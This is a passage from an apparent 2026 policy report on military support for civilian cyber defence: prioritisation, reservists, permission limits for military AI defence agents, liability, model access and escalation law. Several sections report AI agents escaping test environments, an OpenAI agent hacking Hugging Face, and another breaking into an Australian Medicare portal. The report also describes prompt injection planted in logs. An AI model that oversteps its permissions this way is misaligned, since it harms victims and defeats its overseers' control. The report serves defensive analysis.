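
Danger to life is a good starting point for deciding whom to help first, and it puts hospitals and drinking water near the top. But waterworks need electricity, so a team sent to the power company may do more for the water supply than one sent to a waterworks. Priority should also depend on how much difference the team would make. Another day's wait may do little further harm to a city whose servers criminals have already encrypted, but it could be much worse for a hospital where the intruder is still moving through the network. A large phone company can probably hire its own contractor,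 so a town that can't afford one may need the team more.

Even a good ranking of who gets help first leaves ties. In the Argentine case, the attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations, all of which would have a strong claim to help.

The choice also depends on who makes it. A defence ministry may well give priority to the networks its bases rely on, while a health ministry will not. Estonia's draft rules of 2013 left the decision to the commander of the Defence League, so a military officer would have had to compare civilian needs. It seems better for the civilian cyber agency to set the priorities beforehand and tell operators roughly where they stand, so that those near the bottom know to budget for a contractor. Publishing the full list would be a mistake, because an attacker could hit a high-ranked target to draw the teams away from the intended one.

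Victims who share one weakness, as the American water systems did in July 2026, don't need to wait their turn for a team. They can all receive the same instructions, and a specialist can talk several crews through them by phone in a day. The teams can then go where the intruder is doing something unfamiliar.

### The same defenders, counted twice

The calculation above assumes that the teams are free to go. Reservists and volunteers often have civilian jobs defending the networks that attackers would target. In another made-up case, a reserve has 60 specialists, 25 of whom run security for operators. If an attack hits one city, calling up all 60 makes sense because it moves people from quiet networks to a busy one. If it hits the whole country, the call-up takes 25 defenders away from networks that are probably under attack too, and puts them on ones they know less well. The country gains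 at most 35 people, and fewer if some of those work for security companies that operators are already calling.

A reserve is therefore more useful in a local emergency than in a national one, when a government would most want to mobilise it. A register of reservists' employers would show how many people a call-up actually adds. Governments could then exempt the operators' key staff and recruit more from universities, software companies and the recently retired.

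Shifts further reduce the number of specialists available at any one time. The NCSC officials quoted by Martin describe an attacker "that never needs a break". A week has 168 hours, so it takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks to staff one post day and night. The 15 specialists whom Minnesota sent to Winona County could keep three posts filled around the clock.

War increases competition for military cyber specialists, because the armed forces then need them for their own networks and for operations abroad. No public account suggests that the war with Iran kept Guard teams away from American waterworks in July 2026, but a longer campaign against power or telecoms would be a harder test of their availability.

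### Fewer incidents and slower ones

All of this matters less if most attackers never get in. The NCSC officials think good practice would stop nearly everything they have seen, and Mandiant traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check.

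In the two-team example, preventing six of every eight incidents brings the load back to two a month without adding soldiers. Getting the same slack by recruitment would take eight teams. That is a strong argument for spending on routine prevention first, though prevention has limits. Software flaws were the most common way in during 2025, at 32 percent of Mandiant's cases, and the company estimates that attackers on average began using a flaw seven days before a fix existed. Prompt updating can't stop attacks that come before the fix.

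Automation also helps defenders, who use generative AI to find flaws in code and to work through large amounts of network data quickly, according to GAO. If this halves the length of a hunt, it adds as much capacity as doubling the number of teams. But defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, according to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects the technology to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defence is still too immature to rely on. The agency also warns that the noise that now gives AI-driven attacks away may fade if future frameworks prioritise stealth.

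The intruders that most worry armed forces often work slowly. The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. A hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. Human teams have time to find such intruders, but if they come only on request they may waste it, because an operator who doesn't know about an intruder has no reason to ask for help. Long intrusions are therefore a reason for a standing deployment, in which teams search for intruders before anyone has detected one.

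The hunters also need logs to search, and Kutscher notes that many organisations delete theirs after 90 days. A team that arrives on day 122 of an intrusion may then find the intruder but no trace of how they got in, and could leave that route open.

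## What should military AI agents be allowed to do on civilian networks?

A fast intruder can do serious damage before an outside team logs in, so software has to handle much of the first hour of defence. Several armed forces are building AI agents that could do some of this work. The agents they have described so far work on military networks, and no public account appears to show one acting inside a civilian operator's network. Governments can therefore still decide what these agents may do on civilian networks before the first one is deployed there.

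### What military defenders already automate

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten soldiers and civilians, in April 2026 to build AI agents. Each agent has a job, such as data engineer or host analyst (who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder), and is trained to the standard the Army sets for a person in that job. A human then watches the agent on a mission and corrects its mistakes, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026).

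DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that by August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders, and the Pentagon would probably send one if a power company needed federal help. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force has built and trained these agents and had them practise in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They move gradually into the Army's own network. Eubank did not say that the full team had handled a real intrusion.

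People still supervise all of this work. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do alone. Eubank said an agent had finished in two days a job that took an analytics support officer six months. He didn't describe the job or say how anyone had checked the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents would perform on other tasks.

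*Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the Army's own account, describes two simpler tools that are also in use, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which let analysts question the Army's store of security data in ordinary language. Project Griffin's agents would respond to intruders as well as find them. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for this $2.6 million pilot in October. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Army also wants agents for hacking its adversaries.

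Singapore's armed forces are already trying out forensic agents. The defence ministry's technology centre, CSIT, has a platform called ACUBE that automates much of malware analysis, and a threat-detection system called NEMOS (CSIT, *Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies Unveils New Digital Defence Hub*, 2025). The trials closest to civilian networks are under civilian control. Teo said in July that CSA had launched a scheme to pilot AI-enabled security operations with suppliers across critical infrastructure.

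### How often do agents get it wrong?

Eubank said in October that none of his command's agents "have strayed to this point", but he did not say how many tasks they had carried out. Without that number, we can't estimate how often they might fail. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing has gone wrong in 300 tries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100. At that rate, an agent that acts thousands of times a day would fail many times a day.

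In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. An Army official called the incident a "reality check", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). These agents were not defending a network, but they went beyond what their makers intended, and a defensive agent on a waterworks' network could do the same.

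Singapore's government and Google also ran a trial of agents for general tasks. It showed strong potential for automation but also risks in oversight and security, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox*. The trial is weak evidence about network defence, where an opponent tries to make the agent fail. An intruder could, for example, write text into a log that the agent then treats as an instruction. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that draft guidance from CSA warns of this kind of deliberate manipulation.

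The Army has not given a false-alarm rate in its public accounts of these projects. Even a low rate can make most alarms false, because intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and program launches, and an intruder causes ten of them. A tool that catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000 would raise about 110 alarms, 100 of them false. If it isolated a computer after every alarm, it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

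### A ladder of permissions

Whether an agent should be allowed to act without waiting for a person depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *L* the harm avoided by acting at once instead of waiting, and *C* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 10 units. Cutting off a healthy laptop does perhaps 1 unit of harm, so the agent should act when it is more than about 9 percent sure, a threshold the poor alarms in the example just meet. If a mistake stops a pump and does 90 units of harm, the agent needs to be 90 percent sure. But if someone on duty can answer within minutes, waiting does much less harm. With *L* at 1 unit, the thresholds rise to 50 and 99 percent. Staffing a night shift therefore partly removes the need to give an agent more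 freedom.

The table applies this reasoning to five permissions, from the least to the most dangerous.

| Permission | Main benefit | Worst plausible error | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Searches more records than people can | Exposes company data, or misses an intruder and reassures everyone | The operator, once, in the access agreement |
| Propose a fix | Saves hours of diagnosis | A tired technician accepts a harmful fix | The operator's engineer, for each fix |
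| Isolate an office computer | Stops an intruder from spreading within seconds | Cuts off hundreds of machines at once, including a hospital's admissions desk | The operator, in advance, for listed machines and up to a fixed number |
| Change a firewall | Blocks an attacker's address across the whole network | Locks out the staff or suppliers who maintain the plant remotely | The operator, in advance, for blocks that expire; a named employee for each permanent change |
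| Touch operational technology | Might interrupt sabotage in progress | Injures someone, ruins equipment or makes water unsafe | The plant engineer on duty, for each action |

Some commercial and military designs already limit what an agent can do without a person's approval. According to its documentation, a server-defence tool from rfxn lets its agent read data freely and block a new address automatically, but gives the administrator 15 minutes to veto the block. A person must approve each destructive action, and the tool makes a backup first. A separate program also checks every command, so the agent cannot get around a limit by labelling a dangerous action as harmless. Any military agent on a civilian network should have a check like this, because the model may not reliably follow a written instruction, such as one to stay off the pump controllers.

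The Army's requirements for Project Griffin say that administrators must be able to set how confident an agent must be before it responds, reverse its commands, and stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. The system must also record everything it does. The agent's commands range from temporary firewall blocks to installing updates. The Army wrote these rules for its own network, where it bears the consequences of a mistake. On a waterworks' network, the operator should also be able to set the confidence thresholds and stop pending actions. The commander of the military team could refuse an action but shouldn't be able to approve one that the operator has ruled out.

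The case for letting an agent act alone on plant equipment is that sabotage can be fast. If an attacker is changing a chemical dose, waiting even a few minutes for an engineer might be too long. However, a plant can guard against this with limits that no computer on the network can change, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Such limits also work when the agent is wrong or an attacker has taken control of it.

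### The server that also feeds a pump

Suppose a waterworks lets a military agent isolate office computers whenever it is at least 60 percent sure of an intrusion. Just after 2 a.m., the agent finds a server exchanging data with an address that attackers have used before. It is 75 percent sure of an intrusion, so it isolates the server. The waterworks had listed the server as an office computer, but the server also relays the water level in a storage tank to the controller that runs the pump.

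The controller now has no reading. Its next step depends on how an engineer programmed it, perhaps years ago. It may fall back on a float in the tank, in which case nobody notices anything. It may instead keep the pump running until the tank overflows, or stop the pump. If the pump stops for long enough, pressure falls and customers may have to boil their water, as in Clayton County.

The agent may have been right about the intruder. In an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which Teo described in July, the attacker picked out a server on the office network because it was connected to the control system. Defenders would have had good reason to isolate it. The mistake in the waterworks case was to apply a threshold suitable for a laptop to a decision about a pump. An undo command would restore the reading, but it would also reconnect the possible intruder and could do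 nothing about water already in the pipes.

A better response would block the server's connections to the internet and to other office machines, leave its link to the controller open, and call the duty engineer. The engineer could switch the pump to manual control and then approve full isolation. This would take some minutes. A program already on the server could still reach the controller during that time, but a person who understands the pump would be watching it.

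An agent can isolate machines without disrupting a plant only if it knows which ones the plant depends on. Many small operators probably have no list of these machines. It seems safer to let the agent isolate only machines that someone has checked, and to limit it to reading data and proposing actions on the rest. Soldiers or volunteers could help draw up the list long before an attack.

### Who is liable?

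None of the seven countries appears to have a law specifically for damage caused by a military AI agent. Leong (2026) told a defence conference in Singapore that "Machines cannot carry responsibility" (*Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*). People and institutions have to carry it, but existing rules divide it among them in different ways.

The customers without water would turn first to the operator. Singapore's revised code of practice makes the boards of such companies directly answerable for cyber resilience, Computer Weekly reports. That helps a regulator find out why nobody had documented the server's second function, but the code doesn't settle whether the company can recover its losses from the military.

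Germany's rules on administrative assistance come closest to settling who is responsible if a military agent wrongly isolates a server. The mistake would mostly be the Bundeswehr's responsibility, because it concerns how soldiers carry out a task and not whether the task is lawful. In Singapore, the immunity that comes with a minister's emergency certificate could leave a company with nobody to sue. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. Government lawyers might well argue that choosing how much freedom to give an agent is such a decision.

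The access agreement can settle much of the question of who pays for damage in advance. If the agent exceeds its written permissions, the military should pay, whether the cause was bad training or a fault in a contractor's software. If the software was at fault, the military can then try to recover the money from the contractor. If the civilian cyber agency ordered the action or set the threshold for it, the agency should share the cost. If the operator wrongly listed a server as safe, it should bear the loss, but less of it if a military team had checked the list and missed the error.

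Even a fair division of liability may come too late for a small waterworks, which can run out of money before a lawsuit ends. A government that wants operators to accept these agents could compensate them first and dispute liability with the other parties afterwards. The operator also needs its own copy of the agent's record of actions, because if the military keeps the only copy, the operator can't show which command stopped a pump.

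### Who gets the strongest models?

Task Force Lexington has avoided the most advanced commercial models, partly because of their cost, though companies still support its work. Elsewhere the Army relies heavily on industry. In April 2026 it worked through a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific with executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

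The developers of the strongest models for finding software flaws have restricted access to them, because attackers could use them too. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly. CISA was not one of them, although other US agencies were already using the model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Companies that specialise in securing critical infrastructure also seemed largely absent from the group (Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026)). CISA gained access in June, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026).

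By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of its own model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) also reports that the public version of Anthropic's next model passed some high-risk security requests to a weaker model, which could divert legitimate requests too. A defender without special access might discover this restriction during an attack.

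The US government has since claimed a role in these choices. A White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. The government also helps to choose those partners. According to the think tank IAPS, the director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers after consulting CISA and others. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a military body has considerable influence over a scheme that also serves civilian defenders. Minto notes in *Beyond the Beltway* that the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including these models where appropriate.

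Defenders can also lose access to AI models. *Anthropic Restores Access to Mythos 5 Cybersecurity Model* (Situational Intelligence, 2026) reports that in late June, Anthropic was restoring its newer Mythos 5 model to selected American infrastructure operators after a notification from the government. These operators must therefore have lost access for a time. Losing access is a greater worry for other countries. Singapore plans to use the "best available" models for cyber defence, and if those are American, a decision by the US government or an American AI company could affect what its defenders can do.

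Restricted models may matter less than the competition for them suggests. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that researchers linked several agents running a freely available, middle-ranking model and found ten unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical. Both defenders and attackers could use the same method without anyone's permission.

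Teo says that AI has moved the bottleneck from discovering weaknesses to acting on them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that access to AI models needs to come with quick ways to rank and fix the flaws they find. Lawfare criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for having no concrete plan to turn access into better defence for the organisations that need it most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the federal government to make sure that infrastructure operators get capable models at a reasonable cost. A small waterworks would probably gain more from a good free model and a technician to install the fixes than from the strongest model alone.

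A military unit that builds its agents on a restricted model should keep a second model ready, preferably one it can run on its own computers, and test it under the same permissions. Agents can behave differently when their model changes, so the confidence thresholds an operator accepted for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

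## Does military involvement make escalation more likely?

Military involvement makes escalation more likely mainly when soldiers act abroad or when their presence changes how a government interprets an attack. Escalation means that a dispute moves to more dangerous methods, in the worst case from cyberattacks to bombing. An AI agent with the wrong permissions can stop a pump on a waterworks' own network, but the same kind of mistake on a server in another country can start a dispute between governments. Most of the military help that cities and companies have received so far took place inside their own country's networks with the owner's consent, which threatens no other state.

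### How a defender could make matters worse

Ransomware on a city's servers is normally a matter for the police, and it remained one in St. Paul, where the National Guard helped to reset passwords while the FBI pursued the criminals. Under Japan's law, however, the prime minister can send soldiers to defend infrastructure only against a grave, organised attack from abroad, so publicly ordering them in would amount to accusing a foreign attacker. Ministers might find it hard to back down if the attackers turned out to be ordinary criminals.

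People's willingness to retaliate can depend on who the attacker is. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, cite an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which Americans were more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals. The experiment varied the attacker and not the defender, so it doesn't show that deploying soldiers has the same effect. But it suggests that a government should be careful about any step that implies a foreign state is responsible.

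Defensive operations can also look like preparations for an attack. A defender may break into a foreign network for early warning of what hackers there are planning. An owner who finds the intruder can't easily tell whether the aim was to watch the network or to shut it down later, because both need the same access. Ben Buchanan, a political scientist, called this the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book. Both sides may want only to be safe, yet each sees the other's intrusions as a threat and responds with more of its own. Searching a domestic phone company for intruders creates no such fear by itself. But US Cyber Command both defends networks and disrupts attackers abroad, so a foreign government has little reason to regard its work there as purely defensive.

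Disabling an attacker's server can draw in a country that has done nothing wrong, because the server may be a hijacked router there, as in the Polish case. If a foreign military unit deletes a program from the router and the router fails, its owner will complain to a government that may never have heard of the original attack. Meanwhile, the attacker can move to another machine.

Automated replies could turn a mistaken strike into an exchange of attacks. Suppose a military agent sees a server at a foreign university attacking a power company and disables it, but the server also runs the appointments system of the university's hospital. An agent run by the other country's armed forces then traces the intrusion to a military address and disables the machine it came from. Both agents have followed their rules, and the two foreign ministries may learn of it only hours later. No government has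 said that it lets an agent strike abroad unsupervised, though the US Army wants agents for hacking its adversaries. The case for speed is much stronger when an agent isolates a laptop on its own side's network, because it can act in a second without alarming another government.

### When does acting on a foreign server break the law?

The main guide to the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Its 154 rules are not binding, but governments commonly use them as a starting point.

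The experts agreed that a state violates another's sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage or stops equipment from working there, or if it interferes with a function that belongs to government, such as holding elections. They could not agree about lesser effects, such as the deletion of a hostile program from a server that then keeps working normally.

Governments disagree about whether sovereignty by itself prohibits cyber operations in another country's systems. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that the general principle of sovereignty does not create a separate ban on such operations. But France's defence ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach French sovereignty. The US Defense Department's top lawyer argued in 2020 that states' practice was too varied to establish a general ban. Germany, the Netherlands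 and Japan treat sovereignty as a binding rule. British officials could therefore regard an operation on a server in Paris as lawful while French officials regarded it as a violation.

A state can justify an otherwise unlawful operation as a countermeasure, a step taken to make another state stop breaking international law. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and must end when the other state complies. Before acting, the victim must normally demand that the other state stop, and must also give notice of the countermeasure except in an emergency. Britain says that there is no absolute duty to give notice of a cyber countermeasure. Countermeasures are lawful only against the state responsible, so a government that takes them against the wrong country breaks the law itself, even if its mistake was honest.

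That makes countermeasures a poor fit for criminals who work for no state. A government can instead plead necessity, which does not depend on who the attacker is. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Disabling a hijacked router while attackers are using it to shut down a hospital might qualify. An intruder who has sat quietly in a network for months would be a harder case, because the danger may not be imminent.

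Allies also disagree about whether a state that has not been attacked may take countermeasures in support of one that has. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that it may, and France rejected this view the same year. A military cyber unit that acts for an ally therefore has weaker legal cover than one that acts for its own country.

### Force, armed attack and the uniform

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states but allows self-defence after an "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The *Tallinn Manual* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons.

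| What the operation does | Usual legal category | What the victim may do | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies data and damages nothing | Espionage, which international law does not ban outright | Expel diplomats, impose lawful sanctions | Whether breaking in violates sovereignty |
| Disables computers or disrupts a government function | Violation of sovereignty, or unlawful intervention if it coerces the state | Take countermeasures without force | Whether sovereignty is a separate rule |
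| Causes limited physical harm, comparable to a small use of weapons | Use of force | Take countermeasures without force | The United States also allows self-defence |
| Kills many people or destroys property on a large scale | Armed attack | Use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence | Whether severe economic harm is enough |

The manual's experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh when deciding whether an operation amounts to force. Severity matters most, but a close link to military operations also makes that conclusion more likely. This is the clearest way, under the law, that military involvement could by itself increase the risk of escalation. If police officers and soldiers each disabled the same foreign server with the same effect, the state hosting it would be somewhat more likely to regard the soldiers' operation as a use of force.

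The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 would probably not count as an armed attack, since nobody lost heating or was hurt. They could arguably count as a use of force because they ruined controllers. NATO members said in 2021 that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, but they did not say how many attacks it would take or how serious they would have to be.

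A separate political commitment covers critical infrastructure. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven UN norms for how states should behave. One is that a state should not knowingly carry out or support cyber activity that breaks its legal obligations and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. The General Assembly endorsed the norms, but they are voluntary. The infrastructure norm also does not cover the most worrying case, an intruder who has damaged nothing yet and is waiting for a crisis.

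Under another of the norms, states should not harm each other's emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Poland's military response team belongs to the defence minister, so Poland has a good reason to keep the team's work separate from offensive operations. States should also prevent attackers from using their territory. In November 2025, Singapore convicted three Chinese nationals for cyber operations against foreign governments. *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, 2026) presents the convictions as evidence that Singapore takes this commitment seriously.

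### When a phone network becomes a target

In a war, an enemy may attack soldiers and military objectives but not civilians or civilian property. A civilian network becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would give the enemy a definite military advantage. A phone network that carries an army's orders may meet that test even if most of its traffic is civilian calls. The *Tallinn Manual* treats equipment used for both civilian and military purposes as a military objective. An attacker would still have to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

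A waterworks does not become a military objective just because soldiers are there clearing malware from it. Drinking water supplies have extra protection in war, as hospitals do. But the soldiers and their equipment are lawful targets. Permanent military sensors on a phone network would be riskier if their data helped the armed forces plan operations, because an enemy could then argue that the network contributed to the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urges states to separate military from civilian systems as far as they can.

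Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a warring party's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction; it must cause that harm directly; and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A phone company engineer who removes an intruder from the billing system would very probably stay protected. An engineer who traces enemy hackers and gives the army their location for a strike probably would not. Defending a military network against an enemy operation is less clear-cut.

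The ICRC and the US Defense Department also disagree about how long civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection from attack. The ICRC holds that a civilian who takes part occasionally regains protection after each act, while the Defense Department rejects the idea that someone can repeatedly go in and out of protection. The difference could matter a great deal for a volunteer who works at a bank by day and helps a military unit at night.

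The legal meaning of "attack" is in dispute. The ICRC counts any operation that disables a computer or network as an attack, whatever the method, so disabling a civilian network is prohibited. Israel holds that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury. On that reading, an enemy could switch off a civilian phone network without legally attacking it.

### Do cyber operations lead to war?

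Cyber operations between states have seldom led to escalation. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber actions between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They found few attempts at a decisive blow and concluded that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. The data can't include operations that both sides kept secret, and they end well before attackers had AI agents.

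Cyber operations have sometimes replaced more violent responses. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States replied with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes, as the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) recounts. The clearest case of force used in response to hacking came a month earlier, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

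The Atlantic Council paper, also by Jensen and Valeriano, reports a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the possible responses included cyber operations. Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, chosen by 9.9 percent of Americans, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. Among Americans, the share ranged only from 8.4 to 11 percent across the four versions of the scenario, so the cyber elements made little difference.

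Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when cyber options were available. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give states a way out of a crisis. According to a critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, such studies didn't test this claim, so it is an extrapolation. The criticism is fair because respondents chose an opening move in an invented crisis and never saw how the other side reacted, whereas escalation usually takes several moves.

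Other surveys have similar findings and similar weaknesses. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes one in which 800 online respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 percent of the time, though the result seemed to depend on the kind of government involved. Slides published by NSI (2018) describe an experiment by Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, in which Americans read one of nine versions of an attack on a power plant. The versions differed in the weapon used (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effect (economic harm, deaths or nuclear fallout). In the study that Schneider published with Sarah Kreps in 2019, people were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for other attacks with comparable effects.

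Officials and experts have shown similar caution in war games. Schneider's review of American games from 2011 to 2016 found that players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. In the one exception described in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the leader of the American side used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. Because only a few people are in charge in a real crisis, one bold leader could break the pattern there too.

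A later wargame by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, with 580 players, tested whether weaknesses in nuclear command systems would tempt anyone to strike first. Fear of those weaknesses did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons. The researchers saw more danger in overconfidence about a side's own cyber weapons, and in players who responded to their weaknesses by handing decisions to subordinates or machines. That finding is a reason for military cyber units to limit automated responses to their own networks.

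None of these studies compared a military defender with a civilian one. They offer good evidence that hacking rarely leads to war but only indirect evidence about whether sending soldiers to a power company changes that.

### The argument from fear

Some scholars doubt that the calm will last. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines a future crisis between the United States and China in which one side finds the other's hackers in its systems. The victim can't easily tell whether the intruders are spying or preparing a major attack. If it expects war within days, it might use force before it loses its power grid or communications. Volt Typhoon's presence in American infrastructure makes this a practical concern.

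A War on the Rocks article suggests that cyber conflict has stayed contained partly because rivals learn each other's limits through tacit bargaining, and because cyber operations give leaders under pressure to act a non-violent option. Both explanations could fail in a severe crisis. Another War on the Rocks contributor suggested after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that cyber operations may have relieved pressure only because states at the time usually wanted to calm things down. A government that believes hacking never escalates may also take risks that lead to escalation.

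The record is compatible with the fear of escalation, since most of the known cases come from times when neither side expected a war. The attacks on American waterworks in July 2026 came after war with Iran had begun, so they don't show whether hacking could start one. The evidence supports being fairly relaxed about military help in ordinary times, but much more cautious about intrusions into a rival's power grid or military command systems during a confrontation.

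### Intrusions that nobody ordered

To find out who is behind an intrusion, analysts compare the attackers' code, servers and working hours with those seen in earlier intrusions. AI weakens these clues. An agent can work at any hour and write new code for each victim, and hundreds of attackers who download the same framework leave similar traces. Companies that run commercial models can sometimes help because they see the attackers' instructions, as Anthropic did in 2025. They can't see the instructions if the attacker runs an open model on private computers.

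The Australian case of June 2026 adds the possibility that no person chose the target. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told officials that the agent had made the server carry out commands without a password, read parts of its program files, and created a small test file. (The summary of an early article by Hall, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, said that the agent had accessed health care records, but the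 government has found no evidence that it saw patients' records.)

Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to report it. OpenAI emailed the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's defence minister before the company sent the warning. The minister says he doesn't know what Altman knew at the time.

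The agent had run commands on an Australian government server, listed its files and tested whether it could write to the server. If staff had found these traces in June with no email to explain them, the activity would have looked much like the work of a spy preparing to return. Officials brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, which is part of the defence portfolio. Cory Alpert, in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, points out that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political choice if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation. Officials had weeks to investigate this incident, but in a crisis they might have minutes.

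The law helps only if someone establishes the facts. A state answers for a private company's actions if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, and nobody suggests that Washington ordered this intrusion. Australia therefore had no basis for countermeasures against the United States. The debate has turned to domestic law instead, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts want the company charged. Stone notes that OpenAI, whose software broke in, holds almost all the evidence, so a victim has to rely heavily on its account.

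A state that had ordered an attack could now blame a runaway AI agent, and the excuse would sound more plausible than it did a year ago. Sukin and Hedgecock tested how people react to attacks that a state can deny, whether or not anyone believes the denial. In their experiments with US Military Academy cadets, deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to want to escalate, but they wanted a milder response than they did after attacks that a state couldn't deny. Cadets are closer to military decision-makers than the general public is, though they have never had to make such a decision. If the result holds for governments, the runaway-agent excuse would make the response milder but wouldn't prevent it.

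AI can also mislead the defender. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report produced with the help of AI circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The incident did not involve network defence, but a military unit that uses AI to decide who attacked a power company could make the same kind of error. A second team should check the evidence without the AI's summary before any minister accuses a state.

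### Singapore's half-accusation

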